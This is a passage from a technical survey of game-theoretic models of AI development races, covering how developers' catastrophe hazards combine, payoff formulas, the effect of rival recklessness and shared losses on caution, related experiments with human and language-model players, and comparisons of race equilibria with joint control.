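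Whether the objection applies to a race depends on who hears about a near miss. If three developers each stop only after their own near miss, each has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the total is 27 percent. If all three stop after anyone's near miss, the total is 10 percent. Rivals may hide their near misses or ignore each other's, so assuming independence is more defensible between developers than within a single developer. But a model of a race with mandatory incident reporting should let the hazard fall after a reported near miss.

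### Catastrophe before the first success

The yearly figures so far assume that nobody wins during the year. In a race, the danger lasts only until the first developer succeeds, so an additional developer can shorten the period of danger as well as raise the risk while the race lasts.

With memoryless progress and linear hazard, these effects cancel exactly. Each developer has a success rate μ = x and a hazard λ = bx, so the probability that catastrophe comes before the first success is

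P = b(x₁ + … + xₙ) / [(x₁ + … + xₙ) + b(x₁ + … + xₙ)] = b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.1, the total risk is 9.1 percent for any number of developers, even if their efforts differ. Three developers who each make an effort of 0.1 a year have a total accident hazard of 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for a single developer, but the race lasts about 3 years on average instead of 9. If the hazard is convex in effort, the number of developers n still cancels out as long as they all make the same effort and adding a developer doesn't change how hard the others work.

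The result is very different if each developer must complete a fixed amount of work. Suppose that this work carries a cumulative hazard of 0.1 for each developer. With one developer, the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. Three developers working at the same speed take as long as one would, but their combined cumulative hazard is 0.3, so the probability rises to 25.9 percent.

Total risk depends on how much effort the developers spend in total before one of them wins, because under linear hazard each unit of effort carries the same danger, whoever makes it. In a memoryless race, each unit is also equally likely to bring success, so the industry needs one unit on average, however many developers share it. With fixed work, developers can't use each other's progress, so three developers spend three units to produce one technology.

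Many projects are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that a developer needs two breakthroughs in a row, each arriving at random, and that the average work for both is still one unit. The table compares this with the two extremes, for developers working at equal speed with b = 0.1:

| Type of progress | One developer | Three developers, summed hazard | Three developers, averaged hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
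| Memoryless | 9.1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Two random breakthroughs | 9.3% | 13.1% | 4.7% |
| Fixed work | 9.5% | 25.9% | 9.5% |

The last column shows a problem with using averaged hazard in a memoryless race. Each additional developer brings the first success sooner without adding hazard, so the modelled race becomes safer. A modeller could easily mistake this effect of the assumptions for a finding about competition.

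With fixed work, it also matters who speeds up. If the race ends when the fastest developer finishes, the cumulative hazard is

H = b(x₁ + … + xₙ) / x_max

where x_max is the leader's speed. If the leader works at speed 1 and two followers at 0.5, the followers are halfway when the race ends, H is 0.2 and the risk is 18 percent. If the followers catch up to speed 1, the risk rises to 26 percent. If the leader instead doubles its speed, the followers complete only a quarter of their work and the risk falls to 14 percent. This depends on the hazard being linear and on the followers stopping when the leader wins. If they carry on to build their own versions, each eventually adds its full 0.1.

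### Changing the rule inside one model

Two papers change only how the model combines developers' risks. Neither uses hazard rates over time, but a probability of safety corresponds to a cumulative hazard, so the comparison also applies to hazard-rate models.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing power affects safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

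p = B X_p^β and s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power spent on performance and safety, A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how quickly the returns grow. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and losers receive 0, but everyone suffers a loss if a disaster occurs.

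Safety s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). The base version of the model multiplies these probabilities across all developers to get the chance of a safe outcome, which is equivalent to summing their cumulative hazards. In the alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome is the average of the developers' probabilities, weighted by their chances of winning.

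Suppose a careful developer has s = 9, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a careless one has s = 1, or 50 percent. If they perform equally well, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent when both can cause a disaster, and 70 percent when only the winner can. If the careful developer then pulls ahead to a 90 percent chance of winning, with both safety levels unchanged, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 86 percent when only the winner can cause a disaster. It stays at 45 percent when both can, because the careless developer is equally likely to cause a disaster whether it wins or loses.

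Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra. They computed equilibria for many parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them, so their results are regularities and not proofs. Two hold under both rules:

- With identical developers, dearer computing power increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Multiplying both uses of computing power by a factor c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ), so when θ is large, a developer that expands both equally becomes less safe.
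- If disaster is costly to the developers, a large enough subsidy to one of them brings the probability of a safe outcome close to 1. The rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that performance has no value beyond winning.

Other results also depend on the rule. If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance, then under winner-only risk, subsidising that developer is safer than subsidising its rival if and only if θ is above −1. When both can cause a disaster, subsidising the more efficient developer is less safe if θ is low, and safer only if θ is high enough. Jensen and colleagues explain that at low θ, a wider gap pushes the weaker developer to cut corners. The results probably differ because this corner-cutting counts in full under multiplication, but counts under winner-only risk only when the weaker developer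 wins.

The rule also affects whether to support the more cautious developer. Under winner-only risk, if the two developers disagree strongly enough about how easy safety is to achieve, it is safer to subsidise the one that thinks it is hard. This isn't generally true when both can cause a disaster, probably because, as in the example above, helping the careful developer win doesn't remove the danger from the careless one.

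In another example, one developer minds a disaster twice as much as the other. Under multiplication, subsidising the developer that minds less produces more safety at every plotted value of θ. Under winner-only risk with the same parameters, it does so only when θ is moderately high. A government using this model to choose whom to support would first need to decide which combination rule applies.

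Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, move gradually from winner-only risk towards equal responsibility. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which luck matters. Two states have random capabilities up to m and choose safety levels s. Scores, payoffs and enmity e are the same as in the earlier model, but the higher score improves the odds of winning and no longer guarantees a win.

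In the base model, the outcome is safe with a probability equal to the winner's s. The extension replaces this with a weighted average:

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

At γ = 1 only the winner counts toward the total risk, and at γ = 0.5 both developers count equally. The loser can count because a race may include several risky tests before anyone succeeds. For example, the United States failed in a satellite test in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

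Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's hazard gets more weight in the total risk. This holds whether states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The result comes from formulas in the first two cases and simulations in the third.

The reason is easiest to see when neither state knows any capability. Each then has an even chance of winning. Its own safety has weight γ if it wins, when a safe outcome is worth 1 to it, and weight 1 − γ if it loses, when a safe outcome is worth only 1 − e. Shifting weight to the loser therefore makes a state's precautions matter more in the case where it has less to protect. The equilibrium safety level, unless it is at its maximum of 1, is the winner-only level multiplied by

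1 − e(1 − γ)

With e = 0.9 and equal weights, the factor is 0.55. In the simulations, m is 1.44, so in the limit where the higher score always wins, the winner-only safety level is m/(2e) = 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. With equal weights, safety falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and the risk rises to 56 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, since each state keeps less of the benefit of its own precautions. They compare it to air pollution, where states have cut sulfur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, and they attribute the difference to states keeping a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulfur. They also describe a selection effect. When both capabilities are public, the loser is usually the weaker state, which tends to choose less safety, so giving the loser more weight increases the danger. When states know only their own capability, the most reckless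 are the moderately strong ones, which are more likely to win.

However, the weights in this model always add up to 1. If both states choose a safety level of 0.8, the outcome is safe with probability 0.8 at any γ, whereas with two independent sources of disaster that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The model therefore reduces each state's responsibility for the outcome without adding a second source of danger, much as averaged hazard does.

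Multiplying the two safety levels in the same game changes the incentives. A state's precautions then count in full whether it wins or loses. When neither state knows any capability, the condition for the best s gives an equilibrium level of 2 − e times the winner-only level, up to the maximum of 1, so each state is more careful than under winner-only risk. The total risk can go either way, as these figures for e = 0.9 show, again with the higher score always winning:

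| Range of capabilities, m | Winner-only | Equal weights (γ = 0.5) | Both levels multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 60% | 78% | 81% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 56% | 23% |
| 1.62 | 10% | 51% | 2% |

When the range of capabilities is small, cutting corners is a good way to win, so both states are fairly reckless and the second source of danger outweighs their extra care. When the range is large, the extra care outweighs the second source of danger. The finding that a race is more dangerous when losers matter more therefore depends on averaging, and may not hold if a modeller sums hazards instead.

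## Putting survival into each developer's payoff

The total hazard affects developers' choices through what they stand to lose, so the modeller next writes down V, the present value of everything a developer can expect from a race that is still running. From V, the modeller can work out how much a slightly higher hazard would reduce that value, and so how careful the developer will be.

### Building the payoff

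Suppose that all rates are constant. Let μ be the developer's own success rate, M the sum of all success rates including its own, Λ the sum of all hazards, and c what the developer spends per year. If the race is still running, then in the next short interval dt the developer

- wins with probability μ dt and receives W;
- loses to a rival with probability (M − μ) dt and receives L;
- suffers a catastrophe, from whatever source, with probability Λ dt and loses D;
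- spends c dt.

The race is still running at date t with probability e^(−(M+Λ)t), and discounting multiplies anything received then by e^(−rt). Adding up over all dates gives

V = [μW + (M − μ)L − ΛD − c] / (r + M + Λ)

With no hazard and nothing for losers, this is Lee and Wilde's patent-race payoff.

Suppose two developers each have a success rate of 0.2 a year and a hazard of 0.04 a year. If we ignore spending and let r = 0.03, W = 1, L = 0.5 and D = 0, then V = (0.2 + 0.1)/(0.03 + 0.4 + 0.08) = 0.59.

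W and L are values on the day the race ends, so they have to account for any hazard that remains afterwards. Suppose the prize is a steady income that would be worth W if nothing could interrupt it, and a hazard λ′ continues after the race. The prize is then worth (rW − λ′D)/(r + λ′). With W = 1 and r = 0.03, a remaining hazard of 1 percent a year reduces this value to 0.75 if D = 0, and to 0.5 if D = 1. Leaving W at 1 means assuming that winning the race ends the hazard.

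### Hazard as extra discounting

The total hazard Λ is added to the discount rate r in the denominator, so it reduces the present value of future income as r does. With r = 0.03 and Λ = 0.08, a payment of 1 due in ten years is worth 0.33 today, compared to 0.74 without the hazard.

A modeller can easily count survival twice by mistake. They might calculate V with Λ in the denominator and then multiply the result by the probability of surviving the race, or they might take the discount rate from a source that had already raised it to allow for the chance of disaster.

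The hazard, unlike r, depends on what developers do, so a developer can become impatient because of its rivals' carelessness as well as its own.

### Catastrophe as zero or as a loss

Many models, including Gan's and the one in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh, set D = 0, so a catastrophe only ends the developers' income. This is reasonable for a company that cares only about profit, but much less so if the decision-makers expect to die in the catastrophe or if the developer is a state.

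Setting L = 0 as well has the strange consequence that the developer regards losing the race as exactly as bad as the catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues' model has this feature when enmity e equals 1. A modeller can easily make this assumption without noticing, since zero seems a natural payoff for a loser.

Only the differences between W, L and −D matter for how much risk a developer accepts, so D = 0 is a substantive assumption. Fudenberg and Koh point to research on the value of life, where the risk of death that people accept for higher consumption depends on how good their life is compared with being dead. A similar question can be used to choose D: what is the highest probability of catastrophe, p, that the developer would accept in exchange for otherwise certain victory, if the alternative were certain defeat? At that probability (1 − p)W − pD = L, so

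p = (W − L)/(W + D)

With W = 1 and L = 0.5, p is 50 percent if D = 0, 25 percent if D = 1 and 5 percent if D = 9. A developer with D = 0 is indifferent between L and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. If that seems implausible, a larger D is more appropriate.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance were more than about three in a million. If that was the most risk he would accept to raise the chance of victory by 10 percentage points, he valued the loss from catastrophe at about 33,000 times the difference between victory and defeat. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the probability so precisely, but the limit still gives an idea of how large D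 can be.

### What a dangerous rival does to caution

To find what a little more hazard costs the developer, multiply both sides of the payoff formula by its denominator:

V × (r + M + Λ) = μW + (M − μ)L − ΛD − c

If Λ rises by a small amount δ, the right side falls by δD, while the bracket on the left grows by δ. V therefore has to fall by

δ(V + D)/(r + M + Λ)

A developer's own expected loss from hazard is thus proportional to V + D, because in a catastrophe it loses V, the remaining value of the race to it, and also suffers D.

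By the same method, adding δ to the developer's own success rate raises V by δ(W − V)/(r + M + Λ). The ratio (W − V)/(V + D) is therefore the most extra hazard that a developer would accept for each unit added to its success rate, before counting any extra spending. The table shows what happens when the rival in the example becomes ten times as dangerous, with everyone's speed unchanged:

| D | Rival's hazard | V | V + D | W − V | Hazard accepted per unit of success rate |
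|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

A dangerous rival makes the developer less careful for two reasons. The developer has less to protect, because the rival may well destroy it anyway, so V + D falls. It also has more to gain from winning, because a win ends the danger from the rival, so W − V rises. The two quantities add up to W + D, so anything that lowers V weakens the reason for caution and strengthens the reason for speed by the same amount.

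The dangerous rival can also make losing immediately better for the developer than continuing the race. With D = 0, V falls to 0.34, below the 0.5 the developer would receive if the rival won.

In the last row V is negative, but the developer would do worse by quitting. The rival would still have a hazard of 0.4, so the developer's payoff would be (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.4)/(0.03 + 0.2 + 0.4) = −0.48, compared with −0.16 if it stays in. V should therefore be compared with the payoff from quitting, not with zero. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms may race even though achieving the technology has negative expected value.

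All of this assumes that a win stops the rival's dangerous work. Labs in Gan's model don't have this reason to hurry, because each lab's payoff is its discounted stake multiplied by e^(−H), where H includes the hazard from every lab's whole path to completion, even after another lab has finished. If a rival becomes more dangerous without changing its speed, the other labs' payoffs all shrink by the same proportion, so their best speed stays the same. A modeller should therefore decide what losers do after the race before claiming that recklessness spreads from one developer to another.

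The effect of a larger prize also depends on D. If D = 0 and spending is negligible, doubling both W and L doubles V and leaves the accepted hazard unchanged. If D = 1, doubling them raises the accepted hazard from 0.40 to 0.49 in the example with the safer rival. Having more to lose lowers the accepted hazard. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that developers always race when the profits they earn along the way are low, and always hold back when they are high. This fits the cost formula, since a disaster destroys more when current profits are higher.

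### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

It seems to follow that a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI system, and the game ends when one of them does. The system is safe with probability q. The player that deploys it, the leader, pays a cost K. If the system is safe, the leader receives W and the follower L. If it isn't, both lose D:

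Leader: qW − (1 − q)D − K

Follower: qL − (1 − q)D

A player wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the term (1 − q)D, so it cancels, leaving the condition q(W − L) > K. With q = 0.5, W = 1, L = 0 and K = 0.1, leading is better than following by 0.4, whatever the value of D. If D = 10, the leader expects −4.6 and the follower −5, so both players want to deploy first, even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

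Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D, because a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making either player less willing to go first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a player that holds back keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war discourages a first strike.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading now with following now. It assumes that the AI system is deployed at the same time, and is equally likely to be safe, whichever player deploys it. Tan states this assumption, writing that waiting has "no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". The result is therefore about who deploys the system, and it can't show that D has no effect on when anyone deploys it.

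In Tan's model, the probability of safety, q, rises with the time spent on safety research, so a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose that if one player waits, the other deploys a year later, when q has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. If the player that waits is certain to lose the race, its expected payoff is −0.4D, compared with 0.4 − 0.5D for deploying now. Ignoring discounting, waiting is still better whenever D is above 4. Tan accepts a similar point when discussing monitoring, saying that a player that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time would go back to weighing the expected losses and gains, including D.

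D also affects the advantage of leading if the players' systems are not equally safe. If a player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it expects leading to reduce the risk, which adds 0.1 × D to the advantage. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The more such a player fears the catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy first. The same formula implies that a player that thinks its own system is less safe than its rival's becomes more reluctant as D grows.

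In a race where each developer's own research adds hazard, slowing down reduces the danger directly, so the cancellation fails. The following table repeats the earlier calculation for larger values of D:

| D | Hazard accepted, rival's hazard 0.04 | Hazard accepted, rival's hazard 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.19 | 1.02 |

A worse catastrophe always makes the developer more careful here, but as D grows, the accepted hazard falls only towards Λ/(r + M), not to zero. Even a developer that cares only about the catastrophe wants the race to end, because every further year carries the hazard Λ. When the rival is the main source of danger, raising D from zero, however far, reduces the accepted hazard by less than half. Tan's conclusion is therefore too strong for this kind of race, but Tan is right that fear of a shared catastrophe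 restrains developers less than one might expect.

Tan's conclusion holds more fully under frontier hazard. In Polborn's model, developers choose how powerful a technology to build, and if the most powerful one passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe happens and every developer loses 1. The developer at the frontier has a reason for restraint, because its marginal expected loss from adding power is the hazard rate times the sum of this loss and its expected prize, which is V + D again. A developer below the frontier can add power without adding any danger, so the catastrophe, however bad, gives it no reason to hold back. If all the others are already building the most powerful technology they can, the last one gains nothing by building a less powerful one.

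### Private setbacks and the experiments on them

Even in Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the developer responsible for it can't cancel out, so Tan proposes a liability that only the leader would pay. If the follower receives nothing, a liability of 2D for an unsafe system makes the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. The players would have to post the money in advance, since nobody could collect it after the catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests the rule mainly for disasters that people survive. In a hazard-rate race the charge could be smaller, because a developer already counts its own loss of V + D and would only need to pay for the others' losses.

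A more dangerous rival can make a developer more careful if an accident harms only the developer that has it, but less careful if the loss is shared. Suppose that D = 0 and an accident removes only the developer that has it. The other developer then continues alone in a race worth 0.74 to it. When the rival's hazard rises from 0.04 to 0.4, V rises from 0.65 to 0.69, so the developer becomes slightly more careful. With a shared catastrophe, V fell from 0.59 to 0.34.

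*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known race game with private losses. In each round, players choose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe development is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but a player that always chooses it has probability p of losing everything it has earned. A player that chooses it half the time runs half that risk. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

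When the final prize matters much more than the earnings from each round, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives s times as fast but survives with probability 1 − p, so players do better if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from a safe one. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

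Han and colleagues report that these results don't change if the players share the setback. This is probably because a careful player that loses the race has almost nothing left for its rival's setback to destroy. That would be different if the setback could also destroy something players had before the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this game on pairs of people recruited online. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then lose all their earnings from the race, with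 a probability equal to their share of Unsafe choices times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The 338 participants analysed chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned only the comparison between 60 and 90 percent, which showed no significant difference, and added the 10 percent condition later. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices.

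These participants gave up a lot of money. In a race of average length with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59. The opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings come from exploratory analysis.

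The V + D formula can't explain this response, because a rival's Unsafe choices in this game can never destroy anyone else's earnings. The result therefore doesn't support the formula's prediction that dangerous rivals make developers reckless. Participants were probably either copying their rivals or trying not to fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk as a limitation. A direct test of the prediction would let either player's accident wipe out both players' earnings, and would vary one player's accident risk without changing that player's speed.

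In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for the human participants. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini-3-Flash cut its Unsafe choices from 100 to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

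These figures are weak evidence of how an AI system would weigh a catastrophe, because the game again has only private risk and the models may not have understood it. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Choices also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In the five of the seven models tested for this, describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very cautious raised Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

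### Losses outside the race

Even when every developer bears the full loss D, its payoff omits the effects on people outside the race. Gan notes that the labs' joint payoff excludes consumers' benefits and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes, so the speed that is best for the labs together may not be best for society. Tan's social planner likewise counts D only twice, once for each player.

A modeller can include outsiders by giving them a payoff of the same form. Suppose that they gain G when the technology arrives, whoever wins, and lose E in a catastrophe. Their payoff is

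(MG − ΛE)/(r + M + Λ)

If G = 5 and E = 100 in the example with two equally safe developers and D = 0, the outsiders' payoff is −11.8. Their loss from a little more hazard is proportional to −11.8 + 100, or about 88. The corresponding figure for each developer is 0.59, so a developer bears less than 1 percent of the total loss from its own hazard. It would accept 0.70 units of extra hazard for each unit added to its success rate, compared with 0.19 for the outsiders.

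D describes the loss that the developer itself minds, and the modeller uses it to predict the developer's behaviour. If D also includes harm to outsiders that the developer ignores, the model will overstate how cautious the developer is. The outsiders' loss belongs in a separate payoff, which the modeller uses to judge the outcome of the race.

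## Solving for the race and comparing it with joint control

The ratio (W − V)/(V + D) is the most extra hazard that a developer would accept for each unit added to its success rate. To predict how hard developers will push, the modeller compares this limit with the extra hazard that more effort brings. The modeller must do this for all the developers at once, because each one's V depends on what the others do. A similar calculation for developers who decide together gives a benchmark for judging the race. Apart from results credited to a named paper, the formulas and figures below follow by direct arithmetic from standard assumptions: progress is memoryless, the developers' hazards add together, and each developer chooses its effort once.

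### The equilibrium condition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts at which no developer can raise its payoff by changing only its own effort. It is symmetric if identical developers all choose the same effort. The algebra is simplest if we measure effort by the success rate it produces, so that μ = x. This still allows for diminishing returns to research, which make the hazard and the cost rise more steeply with x.

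With X for the developers' total effort and c(x) for what a developer spends per year, developer i's payoff formula becomes

V = [xᵢW + (X − xᵢ)L − ΛD − c(xᵢ)] / (r + X + Λ)

Let λ′ and c′ be the extra hazard and the extra cost per unit of extra effort. As shown above, extra success raises the payoff in proportion to W − V, and extra hazard lowers it in proportion to V + D. Counting the extra cost as well, the payoff stops rising when

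**W − V = λ′(V + D) + c′**

In a symmetric equilibrium, this condition and the payoff formula are two equations in two unknowns, x and V.

Choosing effort once is less restrictive than it sounds. In a memoryless race, a developer whose rivals keep a constant effort faces the same problem every day until the race ends, so it has no reason to change its effort. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, shows that effort in Reinganum's patent race varies over time only because the model has a fixed end date and discounts costs but not prizes.

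If developers differ, each has its own V and its own version of the condition. Georgiadis's lecture notes *Module 11* give an example without hazard, in which a monopolist races a newcomer for a better technology. The monopolist has less reason to hurry because its own success would replace profits it already earns, but it also has more reason to hurry because it has more to lose if the newcomer wins. Which effect is larger depends on the parameter values, and a model with identical developers leaves out both.

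### The joint optimum

Now suppose that the developers choose their efforts together to maximise their total payoff. When one of them wins, the group receives W + (n − 1)L and gives up nV, the value of the race to all of them. A catastrophe costs the group n(V + D). The condition for the best common effort is therefore

**W + (n − 1)L − nV = λ′ × n(V + D) + c′**

The common effort is the best plan for the group if the hazard is convex, because splitting a given total effort equally then produces the least hazard. If the hazard rises less than proportionally with effort, the group would do better to give all the work to one developer. Gan similarly notes that the coordinated speed in the model of AI labs is the best speed common to all labs, but not necessarily the best way to divide the work.

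The joint optimum is also not a social optimum, and the pace of the race can even fall between the two. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that, among makers of AI models, business stealing amounts to about three quarters of the benefit that users get from better models without paying for it. By this estimate, competing firms invest too little. In the paper's simulated market, a social planner would release new models more often than competing firms do, and a cartel would release them less often. The comparison leaves out catastrophe, so it can't show that a dangerous race is too slow, but it does show that a pace slower than the race isn't necessarily better for society.

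### Business stealing and the hazard externality

Subtracting one condition from the other shows what a developer ignores when it decides alone. For each unit of extra effort, the group gains less than the developer does, by

(n − 1)(V − L)

This is business stealing. Each of the n − 1 rivals was in a race worth V to it and now has only L. The group also bears more of the danger than the developer does, by

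λ′(n − 1)(V + D)

This is the hazard externality, since every rival would also lose V + D in a catastrophe.

The hazard externality pushes developers to go too fast whenever V + D is positive. Business stealing can push them in either direction. If V is greater than L, a win hurts the rivals. If L is greater than V, losing is worth more to the rivals than staying in the race, so a win benefits them. The winner doesn't count that benefit, which pushes developers to go too slowly.

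Without hazard, two identical firms invest more than their joint optimum if V is greater than L in equilibrium, and less if L is greater than V, as Doraszelski proves. He describes the first case as a preemption game, in which each firm tries to finish before the other, and the second as a waiting game, in which each would rather let the other do the work.

With hazard, V can be below L and the race can still be too fast. In equilibrium, the developer's own condition says that λ′(V + D) equals W − V − c′. Substituting this into the sum of the two gaps gives

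(n − 1)(V − L) + λ′(n − 1)(V + D) = (n − 1)(W − L − c′)

The hazard no longer appears on the right side. It affects how fast the developers go, but they go too fast exactly when the advantage of winning over losing, W − L, exceeds the marginal cost of effort, c′. If effort costs nothing, the race is too fast whenever winning is better than losing.

The rule also suggests a remedy, sharing the prize until W − L equals c′. One of Doraszelski's numerical examples, which has no hazard, fits this exactly. Its joint optimum is an effort of 0.0853, at which marginal cost is also 0.0853. Two firms choose that effort when the winner receives 0.1580 and the loser 0.0727, a difference of 0.0853.

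### A worked example with two developers

Suppose that two developers each have a hazard of λ = x², with r = 0.03 a year, W = 1, D = 0 and no cost of effort. If both choose x, each has a payoff of

V = x(1 + L) / (r + 2x + 2x²)

and the probability that catastrophe comes before success is x/(1 + x), the same as for a single developer.

The joint optimum is the x that maximises V. Setting the derivative to zero gives r = 2x², so x = √(r/2) = 0.122. The probability of catastrophe is then 10.9 percent for any L, because L affects the size and division of the proceeds but not the best time to collect them.

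For the equilibrium, λ′ = 2x, so the condition is 1 − V = 2xV, or V = 1/(1 + 2x). Setting this equal to the payoff formula and multiplying out gives

2Lx² − (1 − L)x − r = 0

x = [(1 − L) + √((1 − L)² + 8Lr)] / 4L

With L = 0.5, this is (0.5 + √0.37)/2 = 0.554, and the probability of catastrophe is 35.7 percent. The table gives results for other values of L, with the two gaps measured at the effort in each row.

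| Case | Effort x | Business stealing, V − L | Hazard externality, λ′V | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum, L = 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.148 | 10.9% |
| Race, L = 0.1 | 4.53 | −0.001 | 0.901 | 81.9% |
| Race, L = 0.5 | 0.554 | −0.026 | 0.526 | 35.7% |
| Race, L = 0.9 | 0.160 | −0.142 | 0.242 | 13.8% |
| Race, L = 1 | 0.122 | −0.197 | 0.197 | 10.9% |

With L = 0.5, the race ends after about 7 months on average, compared with 3.6 years under the joint optimum. Each developer's payoff is 0.474 instead of 0.602, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down, but neither would want to keep it. If one developer stays at 0.122, the other's best effort is 0.270, which raises its own payoff to 0.649 and lowers its rival's to 0.504. The best reply to 0.270 is 0.371, the best reply to that is 0.437, and the replies keep rising until they settle at 0.554. Repeating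 best replies like this is also a simple way to compute an equilibrium.

When L = 1, the race reproduces the joint optimum, although neither gap is zero. A developer ignores both the danger it poses to its rival and the benefit its own win would bring that rival, and these two omissions cancel.

Business stealing is negative in every race in the table, but with L = 0.5 it is positive at the joint optimum. Starting from that optimum, a developer gains 0.25 for each extra unit of effort, of which 0.102 is business stealing and 0.148 is danger passed on to the rival. As both developers speed up, the race becomes worth less to each of them, and above an effort of about 0.47 losing is better than carrying on. So a statement such as "business stealing causes 40 percent of the problem" is meaningful only if the modeller states the effort at which it was measured.

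Removing one gap at a time doesn't determine the split either. If each developer counted its rival's loss from catastrophe as its own, effort would fall from 0.554 to 0.169 and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 14.5 percent. If each instead counted only its win's effect on the rival, it would raise its effort, since at 0.554 a win is slightly good for the rival. No finite effort would then be an equilibrium in this example. The effects of the two corrections therefore can't be added, and Gan's version of the split also depends on which gap is removed first.

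The results are also sensitive to D. With L = 0.5 and D = 1, effort in the race falls to 0.197 and the probability of catastrophe to 16.5 percent. Under joint control, optimal effort falls to 0.072 and the probability of catastrophe to 6.7 percent.

### When losing is as bad as catastrophe

As L approaches zero in the example, effort grows without limit. With L = 0, the equation for x becomes −x − r = 0, which has no positive solution. Each developer would want to go faster no matter how fast they were all going.

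To see when this happens, keep L, D and the cost of effort at zero, but allow any number of developers and any hazard function. A developer's payoff is then xW/(r + nx + nλ), and the equilibrium condition becomes

r + (n − 1)x + nλ = xλ′

Let ε = xλ′/λ be the elasticity of the hazard, its percentage rise for a 1 percent rise in effort. Then xλ′ = ελ, and

(ε − n)λ = r + (n − 1)x

The right side is positive, so an equilibrium requires ε to be greater than n. With two developers, a hazard proportional to x² isn't steep enough, and with three, neither is one proportional to x³.

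A developer with nothing to lose but the prize cares only about its chance of getting it. Raising effort by 1 percent raises its success rate by 1 percent. It also raises the total hazard, but only by ε/n percent, because the developer produces one nth of that total. If ε is no greater than n, the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which the race ends, by success or catastrophe, rises by less than 1 percent, so the developer's expected prize goes up. Most of the danger comes from its rivals, so its own restraint does little to reduce it.

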